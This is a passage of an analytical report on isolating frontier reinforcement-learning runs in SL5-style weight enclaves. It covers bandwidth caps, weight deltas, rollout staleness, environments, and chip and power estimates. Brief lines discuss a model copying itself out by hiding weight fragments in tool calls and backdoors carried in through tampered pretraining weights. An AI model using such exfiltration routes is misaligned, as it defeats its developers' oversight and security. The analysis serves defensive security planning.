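| Share of development on the protected model | Occupancy for a 30-day final run | Models per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 days | 12 |
| 5 percent | 47 days | 7 or 8 |
| 10 percent | 63 days | 5 or 6 |
| 25 percent | 113 days | 3 |
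| All | 360 days | 1 |

A developer could keep the share low by practising on a smaller model, as DeepSeek did, on an older model, or on one whose weights are already public.

The share is unlikely to be zero, though, because some problems appear only late in a run or at full size. Prime Intellect found that the trainer and the rollout software could assign noticeably different probabilities to the same token, even with identical weights. If uncorrected, this could crash a run after several days. A developer that first met such a problem with its protected model would have to diagnose it inside the enclave. OpenAI did smaller training runs before its largest one, which suggests that developers who are cautious about a model's behaviour will also need some full-sized trials.

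Ten percent seems a reasonable guess, but no developer has published the figure. Suppose a final run would take 30 days without monitoring. Monitoring on the same chips would extend it to 36 days, trials would bring the total to 76, and one two-week pause would bring it to 90. The enclave could then serve four models a year, instead of the twelve possible if each occupied it for only 30 days.

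## Which machines must be inside the enclave, and what may cross its boundary

An enclave has to contain every machine that holds a full copy of the protected weights. Other machines can stay outside if their traffic with the enclave can't be used to leak the weights. In an RL run, the trainer and the rollout fleet have to be inside. The environments could go inside or outside, but both choices cause problems.

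### Which machines hold the weights

Both the trainer and the rollout fleet hold the model's weights, because the trainer rewrites them at every update and the rollout fleet needs them to generate text. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* explains that running a model means doing mathematical operations, such as matrix multiplication, on its inputs and weights, so the computation needs full access to both. One chip may store only a slice of a large model, but the group of chips that serves one copy holds all of it. Encryption can protect the weights on their way to a chip, but the chip has to decrypt them to use them.

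Environments hold no weights, so they can run on separate machines. Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* (2026) describes training a small model with the trainer, the rollout server and the environment on three machines that shared no private network. The environment, a server for the word game Wordle, had no AI chip and could handle 256 sessions at once.

| Part of the run | Does it hold the full weights? | Where it goes |
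|---|---|---|
| Trainer | Yes | Inside |
| Rollout fleet | Yes, one copy per group of chips | Inside |
| Machines that test the model during training | Yes | Inside |
| Storage for saved versions of the weights | Yes | Inside |
| Monitors that read the model's internal activity | They work alongside a running copy | Inside |
| Graders and monitors that are AI models | Only if they are copies of the protected model | Inside if they are |
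| Environments, and graders that run tests | No | Either side |

The rollout fleet affects the enclave's size most. All 4,864 chips of Microsoft's largest RL job would have to be inside, and the trainer used only 768 of them.

An enclave's designer shouldn't count on a small rollout fleet, because Microsoft AI and Prime Intellect both used several times more chips for rollouts than for training. Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2 at Cursor, thinks rollout fleets could be much smaller. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, he calls it a "myth" that RL needs far more computation for rollouts than for training, and blames poorly optimised open-source software. In theory, a perfectly efficient fleet would need only a third as many chips as the trainer.

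When few customers were using its commercial service, Cursor also borrowed that service's chips to generate rollouts. The owner of an enclave could do this only if the commercial service ran inside the enclave too.

### The SL5 draft standard

The most detailed public rules for such a facility are in version 0.1 of the SL5 draft standard, which Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026. The SL5 Task Force (2026) updated the web edition in June without changing the version number.

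The draft describes two layers of isolation. The outer layer is the SL5 Network, which has no connection to any outside network. It may include several data centres and offices, linked by encrypted connections that each pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers. Within this network are the Weight Enclaves, which contain every system with direct access to a protected model's weights. Four rules for these enclaves matter most for RL:

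- Each enclave is in a single facility. A developer may have several enclaves but may not connect them directly by network.
- Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave per second.
- Any transfer too large for that limit has to travel on encrypted physical media, such as a drive that a courier carries.
- Only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed may run inside. The draft bans interactive coding environments there.

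The outbound cap is a last line of defence. Even if attackers get past every other protection without anyone noticing, they can't send data out faster than the hardware allows. Thiergart and colleagues don't set a value for the cap, which would depend on the size of the model and the attackers the developer expects. RAND's example of 5 percent of the weights per year works out to about 13 kilobits per second for a 1 TB model, slower than a mid-1990s dial-up modem.

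The cap depends on the protected model being "substantially larger" than the outputs that need to cross the boundary. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption and write that the developer needs other controls if it doesn't hold.

Incoming data has no such speed limit. It first goes to a physically separate staging area, where software screens it for content designed to corrupt or manipulate a model, and people review what the software flags. The draft acknowledges that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers. Its list of material to screen includes training data, code and prompts, but not pretrained weights. An enclave for the last stage of training would have to bring those weights in from an ordinary cluster, and someone who tampered with pretraining there could plant a backdoor that entered the enclave with the model.

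Each extra machine inside is also expensive to protect. Systems that process protected models need racks with heavy electromagnetic shielding. The AI chips have to encrypt their traffic with one another, block the host computer from accessing their memory and refuse to run unsigned code. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host's processor for some of these protections.

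The draft allows training spread over several sites, but Thiergart and colleagues write that it "may prove infeasible" under the cap, or may need very different methods from today's. Their one speculative example is an RL run whose sites synchronise gradients once a day by exchanging physical media. They ask for other ideas and leave open whether any long-distance network link can be secure enough against a state.

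### What developers send between sites today

Developers who separate the trainer from the rollout fleet now mostly send weight deltas, files that contain only the weights that changed since the last update. Deltas are small because each RL update changes the weights very slightly and the rollout fleet stores the weights at limited precision.

In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) calculate that BF16, the common 16-bit format, can't register a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size. For a weight of 0.02, the threshold is about 0.00008. A typical RL update moves a weight by about 0.000003, so it would take around 26 updates in the same direction to reach it. The trainer keeps a more precise copy of the weights in which these small changes accumulate, but the BF16 copy that the rollout fleet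 uses mostly stays the same.

Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 1 percent of weights changed from one update to the next in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In *RL over Commodity Networks*, Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that 1 to 3 percent changed, including 1.85 percent in a model with 72 billion parameters. Updates therefore still seem to change few weights in larger models.

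| Who reported it | Model | Full copy | One delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.2 GB | 20 to 35 MB |
| Miahi and Belilovsky | 7 billion parameters | 14 GB | 108 MB |
| Fireworks AI | A typical frontier model | 1,024 GiB | 20.3 GiB |
| Cursor | Composer 2, 1.04 trillion parameters | about 1 TB | "a handful of gigabytes" |

The Fireworks AI figures come from *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think*, in which the company promotes its own system. They are consistent with the independent measurements, since 20.3 GiB is about 2 percent of the full copy. Cursor used Fireworks AI's service but reports smaller deltas. Coarser formats register fewer changes, so the reason may be that Cursor ran much of the model at 4-bit precision.

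Most systems send an occasional full copy of the model as well as deltas, so that a site can recover from a lost or damaged file. Fireworks AI reports 94 percent less traffic over 50 updates than sending the full model each time. That matches two full copies and 48 deltas, or about 60 GiB per update on average, three times the size of a delta. The example in Fireworks AI's *Why Building Mega Clusters Is Wrong* also has one full copy every 25 updates, but with typical deltas of 3 to 5 percent.

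Cursor sent a weight delta after every training step. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI says in the podcast that each step took 5 to 15 minutes and that the trainer produced a new version of the weights every 5 to 10 minutes. A delta usually reached clusters on the other side of the world in under a minute.

### Why a remote rollout fleet does not fit under the cap

Suppose the developer caps outbound traffic at 1 megabit per second, an illustrative value about 80 times looser than RAND's example. Up to 10.8 GB could then leave the enclave each day.

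| What leaves the enclave | Size | Time at 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy, one byte per weight | 1 TB | 93 days |
| Full copy, half a byte per weight | 0.5 TB | 46 days |
| One delta of the size Fireworks AI measured | 20.3 GiB | 2 days |
| One delta of 5 GB, roughly what Cursor describes | 5 GB | 11 hours |

The developer might notice a theft within 93 days. But at two days per delta, an RL run of 1,000 updates would take more than five years.

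To update a remote fleet every 5 to 10 minutes with deltas of 20.3 GiB, the connection would have to carry roughly 300 to 600 megabits per second. At that speed a full copy of the weights could leave in 4 to 8 hours, so the cap would protect very little. No other setting solves the problem. If the cap is just high enough for the deltas, then

time for a full copy to leave = time between updates × (size of full copy / size of delta)

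With Fireworks AI's figures, the ratio in brackets is about 50. A thief would get the whole model in about eight hours if the developer updated the fleet every ten minutes, or in 50 days if it updated daily. To make the theft take a year, the developer could update the fleet only about once a week.

Smaller deltas help a little. At 5 GB each, the ratio is 200, and with ten-minute updates the theft would take 33 hours. Sending deltas less often also helps, because many of the same weights change repeatedly. Miahi and Belilovsky found that more than 98 percent of weights were still the same after eight updates, so one delta for all eight would be only about twice the size of a delta for one. That would cut the traffic to roughly a quarter, still far above any cap that would make the theft take weeks.

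The 93-day estimate also applies only to a thief who starts with nothing. If the developer pretrains on an ordinary cluster and isolates only the last stage of training, a thief may already have the pretrained weights and need only the difference between the pretrained model and the finished one. Miahi and Belilovsky cite earlier work in which RL changed 5 to 30 percent of a model's parameters over longer stretches of training. For a model with a trillion one-byte weights, the new values and their positions would take up about 90 to 410 GB, which a thief could send out in 8 to 38 days at 1 megabit per second. A long frontier run might change more of the weights than that. Even so, a developer that pretrains outside the enclave should set its cap by the size of this difference, which could be less than a tenth of the full model.

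### Updating the fleet once a day

The draft would permit a remote rollout fleet in a second enclave, with couriers carrying the updates. One solid-state drive can hold a full 1 TB copy of the model, so delay is a bigger obstacle than storage. At 5 to 10 minutes per update, the trainer makes 144 to 288 updates in a day. With daily deliveries, the fleet's copy would be that many updates old by the time the next drive arrived.

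Developers use much lower limits in practice. Prime Intellect discarded rollouts that were more than eight updates behind. *RLAX* (2025) describes a system for RL on Google's TPU chips and reports similar gains per step with limits of 16 and 32 updates. But it also reports that old rollouts slowed learning in a small test with a 3-billion-parameter model.

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, measured what happens when the gap grows. They trained models with 1 and 3 billion parameters while varying the number of updates between synchronisations, *S*, and the learning rate, *η*, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Training stayed stable only while the product of the two was below a threshold:

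*S* × *η* < constant

So if *S* goes from 8 to between 144 and 288, the learning rate has to fall by a factor of 18 to 36. Each update then achieves less, so the run needs many more of them. Too small a cut may only postpone the collapse, and scores can keep improving in the meantime. Song and colleagues tested plain GRPO without any correction for old rollouts, so better methods may well tolerate longer gaps.

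There is some evidence that they can. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model could still learn much from old rollouts. The harm from training on them came mainly from tokens in low-scoring attempts that the current model had already become much less likely to write. Standard GRPO largely ignores a token once its probability has moved more than 20 percent from its value in the older model. A much wider range restored strong learning early in training, but the method then had to suppress the harmful updates separately. A day's delay at a frontier developer's pace would be a much harder test of such methods.

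Cursor already does one kind of RL slowly, updating its commercial model every few hours based on whether users seemed happy with the results. Each update is very large, and Cassano calls the process "pretty inefficient" because the chips sit idle for long periods.

In the draft standard's example, the sites exchange gradients instead. Each enclave would have its own trainer and rollout fleet, make its own updates during the day, and combine them with the other sites' updates at night. The rollouts at each site could stay fresh, but the sites' models might drift apart.

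Miahi and Belilovsky tested something similar with four trainers that each made several updates before combining them. It worked about as well as constant synchronisation, but the longest stable interval they found was eight updates for one family of models and four for another. In their setup, every rollout worker kept using the last shared version until the trainers combined their work, so old rollouts probably limited the interval more than drift did. They leave open whether a different arrangement would allow longer intervals. Their result therefore doesn't rule out daily synchronisation, but that would mean 144 updates between synchronisations, 18 times the longest interval they found stable.

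Splitting the run wouldn't make the protected area smaller, because both sites would hold a full copy of the weights and need the same protection. It would help a developer that couldn't find enough power or floor space in one place.

If the trainer and the fleet were in separate enclaves, the fleet's rollouts would also count as outbound traffic, and they can be large. To keep training stable, Cursor's rollout software sends back a record of which experts processed each token in every layer that has experts. In a model built like Microsoft's, with 39 such layers that each use 8 of 512 experts per token, that record takes about 2,800 bits per token, 165 times as much as the token itself. A run of 2 trillion tokens would produce about 700 TB of these records, which are easy to move within one building but would take many drives to move between two.

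### Environments outside the enclave

The draft standard seems to favour keeping the environments outside the Weight Enclave but within the air-gapped SL5 Network. In that part of the network, it places the experiments that AI models write and run, on confined machines with few privileges, and an environment for coding tasks does much the same thing as these experiments.

The air gap is still important for these machines. Rollouts are valuable to a thief even without the weights, and the draft lists model outputs among the assets to protect. An attacker who controlled the environments could also falsify scores and so influence what the model learned.

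With this arrangement, the cap applies to what the model writes, because that leaves the enclave, but not to file contents and test results, which enter it.

A model with a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens needs 17 bits to identify each one. The 2 trillion tokens that Erdil once estimated for DeepSeek-R1-Zero would therefore take up

2 trillion × 17 bits ≈ 34 trillion bits ≈ 4 TB

That is about four times the size of a 1 TB model, so the assumption behind the cap fails. Sending this much data at 1 megabit per second would take 13 months. To send it in 30 days, the developer would have to raise the cap to 13 megabits per second, which is fast enough to send out a full copy of the weights in a week.

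R1-Zero's total was probably closer to 21 billion tokens, or 45 GB, far less than the model's size. But 2 trillion tokens is modest for a frontier run in 2026. With 100 billion active parameters, generating and training on that many tokens takes about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of the lowest plausible figure for Grok 4's RL. So the assumption held easily for the first reasoning models, but it probably fails for the largest current runs if everything the model writes has to leave the enclave.

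Ruan and colleagues describe rollouts as "very small" next to the weights, which is true for a single update. But a thief can spread a theft over weeks, so the developer has to compare the weights with the traffic of the whole run, which keeps growing while the model stays the same size. Ordinary compression might cut the traffic by half or more, but the total for a large run still wouldn't be small next to the weights.

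### Sending out only tool calls

Most of a reasoning model's output is thinking that environments don't need. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing it before a response leaves the enclave. For an RL run, the rollout fleet would pass the full text to the trainer inside the enclave and send out only the tool calls, which are the commands the environment has to carry out.

For mathematics and other questions with a known answer, the program that checks answers is small, so staff can test it, sign it and run it inside the enclave. This removes nearly all the traffic across the boundary.

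Software engineering tasks are harder to fit under the illustrative cap. Microsoft AI's median for such tasks is 249 rounds. If tool calls averaged 100 tokens, a rollout would send out about 25,000 tokens, or 53 kilobytes. A million such rollouts a day would need 4.9 megabits per second, five times the cap, and a full copy of the weights could leave in 19 days at that rate. The 100-token average is a guess, and calls that write whole files would be much longer.

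Tool calls also contain free-form code, so a compromised system, or a model trying to copy itself out of the enclave, could hide pieces of the weights in them. The draft calls for monitoring to catch hidden data but relies on the cap if monitoring fails, which is a reason not to raise the cap for convenience.

Thiergart and colleagues also suggest sending out only a high-level plan and having less capable models in the SL5 Network carry it out. This could work for research experiments, but it suits RL badly because the trainer has to learn from the protected model's own actions.

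### Moving the environments inside

The other way to save bandwidth is to put the environments inside the enclave, so their traffic never reaches the boundary. The draft generally recommends this for systems that exchange a lot of data with the model.

The extra hardware is affordable. A job like Microsoft's would need about 500 ordinary servers. Day-long tasks could raise that to nearly 8,000, at which point their power use and floor space would begin to matter. The developer would also have to screen the local copies of software libraries, code search and other services before they enter the enclave.

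The rule about signed code is a bigger obstacle. A coding environment runs programs that the model wrote seconds earlier, which no one has tested or signed. Cursor describes Anyrun, the platform for its environments, as built to run "untrusted code at scale". The draft allows no such code inside a Weight Enclave, so a developer that followed both this rule and the advice on bandwidth could run only the simplest environments there.

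A possible compromise is two zones in one building. The inner zone would hold the trainer and the rollout fleet, under the strict rules on code. The outer zone would hold the environments, with a fast connection to the inner one. The hard cap would apply to whatever left the outer zone. An attacker who took over an environment server might be able to collect the weights there, but would still have to get them out under the cap. The environment servers would therefore need the same physical protection as the AI chips. This differs from the draft, which puts the cap at the edge of the Weight Enclave. But Thiergart and colleagues haven't yet decided whether an enclave needs a separate rack, room or building, so a later version could allow the two-zone layout.

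If everything were in one building, very little data would have to leave it during a run. Even RAND's example limit of about 140 MB a day for a 1 TB model would be enough for training curves, error reports and security alerts.

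## Worked estimates: from compute and days to chips and megawatts

An RL run of 10^25 FLOP that took 60 days would occupy about 20,000 H100s and draw 27 megawatts. Over the same period, a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a high estimate for Grok 4's RL stage, would occupy nearly 600,000 H100s and draw about as much power as the third-largest known AI data centre. Utilisation is poorly known for RL and can change these estimates by a factor of several.

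### The sizing formula

chips = total FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds)

An H100's peak at 16-bit precision is 9.89 × 10^14 floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. Utilisation is the average share of that peak achieved over the whole run, including the time chips spend waiting or restarting. At 10 percent utilisation, one H100 does about 5.1 × 10^20 FLOP in 60 days (5.18 million seconds). Dividing a run's total FLOP by that number gives the number of H100s needed to complete it in 60 days.

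The formula works well when the inputs are known. The company Reflection published most of them for Beam, a model with 23.4 billion active parameters, in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Pretraining on 23.8 trillion tokens takes about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual rule. Reflection's GB300s, with a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second, averaged 18 percent of that speed while training. Only 77 percent of the 21.9-day run went to work that stayed in the final model, so overall utilisation was about 14 percent. The formula then gives 5,700 chips, and Reflection used 6,144.

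### Why utilisation is lower in reinforcement learning

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a utilisation of 5 to 20 percent for RL and 15 to 35 percent for pretraining. Denain and Wu chose these ranges to estimate the cost of Chinese developers' training runs, and did not measure them. Some pretraining runs achieve higher utilisation. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports that Meta reached 41 percent with Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, and that Patel and Nishball's own benchmarks reached about 54 percent.

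RL doesn't use chips' full computing capacity, mainly because they spend time waiting for data from memory while generating text. In tests with a 14-billion-parameter model, *RollPacker* (2025) found that rollouts, the text-generation phase, took up about 70 percent of each training step.

The few very long rollouts in each batch make this worse. They leave some chips idle, and *TIDE* (2026) points out that the other chips have fewer and fewer rollouts to process together. *RollArt* (2025) reports that idle time reached 62 percent of an iteration even in an asynchronous production run on more than 3,000 chips, with five generating rollouts for each one training. Removing that idle time would have shortened training by 22 percent at best.

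The trainer is also less efficient in RL, because rollouts can be very long. Between pretraining and RL, Reflection trained Beam on longer texts, and utilisation fell to 13.7 percent at 32,000 tokens and 7.7 percent at 512,000. Part of that drop occurs because Reflection doesn't count the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which grows with length. During RL, Reflection also saved memory by computing intermediate results twice, and the second computation doesn't count as useful work.

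Denain and Wu give the RL range as 5 to 20 percent in their main text but as 1 to 10 percent in the appendix that describes their simulation. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint of the first range is 10 percent and that of the second is about 3 percent, so the choice of range changes the estimated size of an enclave threefold.

What evidence there is favours the appendix. DeepSeek's figures for R1-Zero imply 2 to 8 percent. For Beam, Reflection used about 10,500 GB300s for roughly four weeks and generated more than 100 million rollouts. If the chips had averaged 10 percent of their peak, they would have done 5.7 × 10^24 operations, which is enough to generate and train on 100 million rollouts of 300,000 tokens each. That would be a very long average, even for a model that can handle a million tokens. With an average of 50,000 tokens, utilisation would have been 1.6 percent, and with 100,000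 it would have been 3.3 percent. (These figures leave out attention and the models that graded the rollouts, so the true values would be somewhat higher.)

A planner who estimated Beam's RL compute from 100 million rollouts of 50,000 tokens and assumed 10 percent utilisation would have planned for about 1,700 GB300s, but Reflection used six times as many. Ten percent is a convenient starting value, but it is probably too high.

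### Power per chip

An H100 is rated at 700 watts, but it needs about twice that once its share of the supporting equipment is included. *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) puts the expected draw of an eight-chip server at 10,200 watts, or 1,275 per chip. Storage, management servers and network switches bring this to 1,389 watts per chip.

That figure doesn't include cooling. Patel and colleagues assume that the equipment runs at 80 percent of its expected load on average, and that cooling and electrical losses add 25 percent to the power it consumes. The two adjustments cancel (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), so the average draw from the grid is also about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives a formula that leads to nearly the same place:

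700 watts × 1.82 for other equipment × 1.14 for cooling and losses ≈ 1,450 watts

Both calculations start from Nvidia's specifications for the same server, so their agreement provides only limited support, but it does make 1.4 kilowatts a reasonable figure for average power draw.

The grid connection must be larger because it has to cover the hottest day at full load. Epoch AI's *Methodology* multiplies the power of the computing equipment (IT power) by 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for other operators. An H100 site would therefore need a connection of 1.7 to 1.9 kilowatts per chip.

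Newer chips draw more power each but less for the same computing capacity. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, added 100,800 B300s (the AI chip inside the GB300) at the start of November 2026, with 206 megawatts of IT power and the computing capacity of 255,000 H100s. That is about 2 kilowatts per chip but 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, roughly 40 percent less than an H100 needs.

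### Three runs of 60 days

The table applies the formula to three sizes of run, with H100s at 10 percent utilisation.

| RL compute | What it represents | H100-hours | H100s for 60 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^23 FLOP | Erdil's early-2025 estimate for DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7 million | 1,200 | 1.6 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | A large run well below the most compute-heavy | 28 million | 19,500 | 27 MW |
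| 3 × 10^26 FLOP | An RL stage equal to a high estimate of Grok 3's pretraining | 843 million | 585,000 | 820 MW |

The smallest run is larger than R1's training, which took 147,000 GPU-hours in total. It is closer to the rough guess of 1.5 million H800-hours for OpenAI's o3. The hardware for a run of this size would fit in a server room.

Beam's RL run is a real example close to the 10^25 case. Its 10,500 GB300s have the peak speed of about 24,000 H100s, and over four weeks they supplied the equivalent of 16 million H100-hours. At 2 kilowatts per GB300, the run would need about 21 megawatts. Reflection calls it one of the largest RL runs by any laboratory that publishes its weights. It used 70 percent more chips than Beam's pretraining and more than twice as much chip time. Microsoft's largest RL job, by contrast, used about 60 percent as many chips as pretraining.

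At 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the facility would be one of the largest data centres in the world rather than a secure annex to one. The chip time alone would cost $1.7 billion at $2 per GPU-hour.

### Changing one input at a time

Each row below changes a single assumption and leaves the others at 60 days, 10 percent and H100s.

| Assumption | 6 × 10^23 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 3 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
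| No change | 1,200 chips, 1.6 MW | 19,500 chips, 27 MW | 585,000 chips, 820 MW |
| 30 days | 2,300 chips, 3.3 MW | 39,000 chips, 55 MW | 1.17 million chips, 1,640 MW |
| 90 days | 780 chips, 1.1 MW | 13,000 chips, 18 MW | 390,000 chips, 550 MW |
| 180 days | 390 chips, 0.5 MW | 6,500 chips, 9 MW | 195,000 chips, 270 MW |
| 20 percent utilisation | 590 chips, 0.8 MW | 9,800 chips, 14 MW | 293,000 chips, 410 MW |
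| 5 percent utilisation | 2,300 chips, 3.3 MW | 39,000 chips, 55 MW | 1.17 million chips, 1,640 MW |
| 3.2 percent utilisation | 3,700 chips, 5.2 MW | 62,000 chips, 86 MW | 1.85 million chips, 2,590 MW |
| B300s instead of H100s | 510 chips, 1.1 MW | 8,600 chips, 18 MW | 257,000 chips, 530 MW |

The developer largely chooses how long a run lasts. Running for 180 days instead of 60 cuts the site to a third of the size but delays the model by four months. Adding chips to a run lowers their utilisation, so a 30-day run may need more than twice as many chips as a 60-day run, and the 180-day row may slightly overstate the number of chips needed.

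Newer chips would cut the power by about a third if they reached the same utilisation as H100s. That is uncertain because faster chips are harder to use fully. Reflection's GB300s reached 18 to 21 percent utilisation in pretraining, compared with 41 percent for Meta's H100s.

The largest run needs about 98,000 H100s if both values are favourable (180 days and 20 percent) and 2.3 million if both are unfavourable (30 days and 5 percent), which is more than any single site could hold today.

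### A check against Colossus

The estimate for the largest run matches the size of xAI's Colossus cluster if the run lasted 90 days at 20 percent utilisation. Under those assumptions, 3 × 10^26 FLOP requires about 195,000 H100s, and xAI announced that it had used a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus had the capacity of 200,000 H100s in February 2025 and 280,000 in late July, shortly after Grok 4 came out. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 195,000 chips draw 273 megawatts, close to the 280 megawatts that Epoch AI lists for Colossus.

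So a run of that size was physically possible, but the match is poor evidence that it happened. The 90 days and the 20 percent utilisation are assumptions, and others fit just as well. A run of 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP at 5 percent utilisation also needs 195,000 H100s for 90 days. The cluster's size limits only the product of utilisation and time, so it cannot distinguish a large, efficient run from a small, inefficient one. The agreement on power adds little, because Epoch AI's method for such clusters also multiplies the number of chips by a standard power allowance, similar to the 1.4 kilowatts per chip used here.

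The short time between Grok 3 and Grok 4 already made 3 × 10^26 FLOP unlikely, and cost is another reason to doubt it. Running 195,000 chips for 90 days takes 421 million GPU-hours. At $2 an hour, Grok 4's whole estimated training budget would buy only 250 million. xAI's own hourly costs may have been lower, but they would have had to be far lower for the run to fit that budget.

xAI's claim of "pretraining scale" more likely referred to chip time. In that case, the conversion from 3 × 10^26 FLOP back to chips should use pretraining's utilisation. At 40 percent utilisation, an RL stage with the same chip time as Grok 3's pretraining would need 146,000 H100s for 60 days and draw about 205 megawatts, a quarter of the figure in the table.

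### Monitoring, spare machines and ordinary processors

The formula covers only the chips that generate rollouts and train on them. An enclave needs at least three additions.

Inference used about 80 percent of the machines in Beam's RL run. If monitoring adds OpenAI's 20 percent overhead to inference, a similar run would need about 16 percent more chips.

Spare machines add about an eighth to the chip count. Reflection gave its main job 64 of the 72 chips in each rack and kept the rest as warm spares, which ran less important work until something failed. It recorded 99 failures during the RL run, and its power supply failed several times, stopping the entire fleet. Software handled about 90 percent of the recorded failures without human help, but some hardware faults went back to the vendor, and each repaired machine had to pass a test of two hours or more before returning to service. An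 enclave will probably need more spares than Reflection had if repairs mean escorting a technician into an air-gapped building or replacing a part that can never leave it.

The environments run on ordinary processors, and moving them inside could increase the site's power demand by anywhere from a few percent to more than half. Microsoft's Fairwater data centres, built for OpenAI, provide a middle figure. Wong and Patel (2026) report in *CPUs are Back* that a 48-megawatt building of processors and storage supports the 295-megawatt main cluster, adding about 16 percent to the cluster's power. They expect this share to rise because AI chips are gaining efficiency faster than ordinary processors and RL environments are becoming more complex.

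The environment servers for Microsoft's largest RL job would draw an estimated 0.5 to 8 megawatts, depending on how long tasks take, compared with roughly 10 megawatts for the AI chips. Patel and colleagues put an ordinary server at around 1 kilowatt, and the job would need about 500 servers at the low end and 8,000 if every task took a full day.

With Fairwater's ratio, the three additions multiply to about 1.5:

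1.16 for monitoring × 1.125 for spares × 1.16 for processors and storage ≈ 1.5

| RL compute | H100s with monitoring and spares | Power with all additions | Power with B300s | Racks of B300s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^23 FLOP | 1,500 | 2.5 MW | 1.6 MW | 9 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 25,000 | 41 MW | 27 MW | 155 |
| 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 760,000 | 1,240 MW | 800 MW | 4,700 |

The additions could overlap, for instance if the monitors ran on the spare machines until a failure. The table also leaves out trial runs, which affect how long the enclave is occupied more than how big it needs to be.

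The number of racks matters because the draft SL5 standard calls for heavy electromagnetic shielding around racks that process a protected model. Shielding 155 racks is a substantial building project, and shielding 4,700 would probably mean designing the whole site around the shielding.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a construction cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, about two thirds of it for computing equipment. At that rate, a data centre with B300s and all the additions would cost around $60 million for the smallest run, $1 billion for 10^25 FLOP and $30 billion for 3 × 10^26. These estimates are for ordinary data centres and exclude the cost of security.

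### Comparison with existing data centres

The largest AI data centres could hold any of these runs, though the biggest run would take up most of the site. The table uses Epoch AI's current estimates for the five data centres with the most power, and chip counts that include monitoring and spares.

| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | Share needed for 10^25 FLOP | Share needed for 3 × 10^26 FLOP |
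|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 2 percent | 52 percent |
| New Carlisle (Anthropic and Amazon) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 3 percent | 93 percent |
| Stargate Abilene (OpenAI and Oracle) | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 2 percent | 75 percent |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 676 MW | 770,000 | 3 percent | 99 percent |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 MW | 769,000 | 3 percent | 99 percent |

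H100-equivalents are a better basis for comparison than megawatts because the sites use chips of different efficiency. New Carlisle, for example, has more power than Abilene but less computing capacity.

These estimates are approximate and will soon be out of date. On 6 November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still ranked Colossus 2 second, at 946 megawatts. Epoch AI bases its power estimates on satellite images, permits and company statements, and about 80 percent of the estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The record power capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a run that would fill Prometheus today may take half of the largest new site in 2027.

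A 10^25 FLOP run would use a small share of a large AI data center. The chips that Abilene added at the start of November could support ten such runs at once, with their monitors and spares. Colossus 1, which Anthropic has agreed to rent from xAI, has the capacity of about 300,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). One run would take 8 percent of that. The run would still need a large machine by the standards of government computing a few years ago. In January 2019, the AI supercomputer with the highest power capacity was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with 13 megawatts.

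The company's total capacity also matters, because chips behind an air gap can't serve customers. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. A 3 × 10^26 FLOP run would have used a third of that capacity for two months, even without counting chips for monitoring or spares, while a 10^25 FLOP run would have used about 1 percent.

All five sites in the table are commercial data centres. Their size shows how much computing a developer can power and cool in one place, but it is weak evidence of how much anyone could protect from a state attacker.

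### Which input matters most

Total compute contributes most to the uncertainty. For a leading developer's RL run in late 2026, anything from 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP is defensible, a factor of 30. Utilisation is next, ranging from 3 to 20 percent, a factor of about 7. The length of the run ranges from 30 to 180 days, a factor of 6, but a developer can decide on it in advance. Power per unit of computing capacity differs by less than a factor of 2 between H100s and B300s.

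The uncertainties in compute and utilisation are connected, and treating them as separate can make the estimate worse. If a published FLOP figure was calculated by multiplying chip time by an assumed utilisation, dividing it by the same utilisation recovers the chip time, even if the assumption was wrong. Dividing by a different utilisation adds an error. For example, Epoch AI's figure for Llama-Nemotron Ultra assumes 30 percent utilisation. Converting it back at 10 percent would give 420,000 H100-hours, but Nvidia reported 140,000.

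If a developer publishes its GPU-hours, dividing them by the hours in the run gives the number of chips directly, which removes both uncertainties. Reflection's figures for Beam, for example, show that a four-week run needed 10,500 chips, whether those chips averaged 2 percent or 10 percent of their peak speed.

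## Does the scale of reinforcement learning defeat last-stage isolation?

The case against isolating only the last stage of training has four premises:

1. Isolating only the last stage is attractive because that stage is small.
2. Frontier RL stages are now comparable in size to pretraining.
3. A developer has to isolate every machine that holds the full weights.
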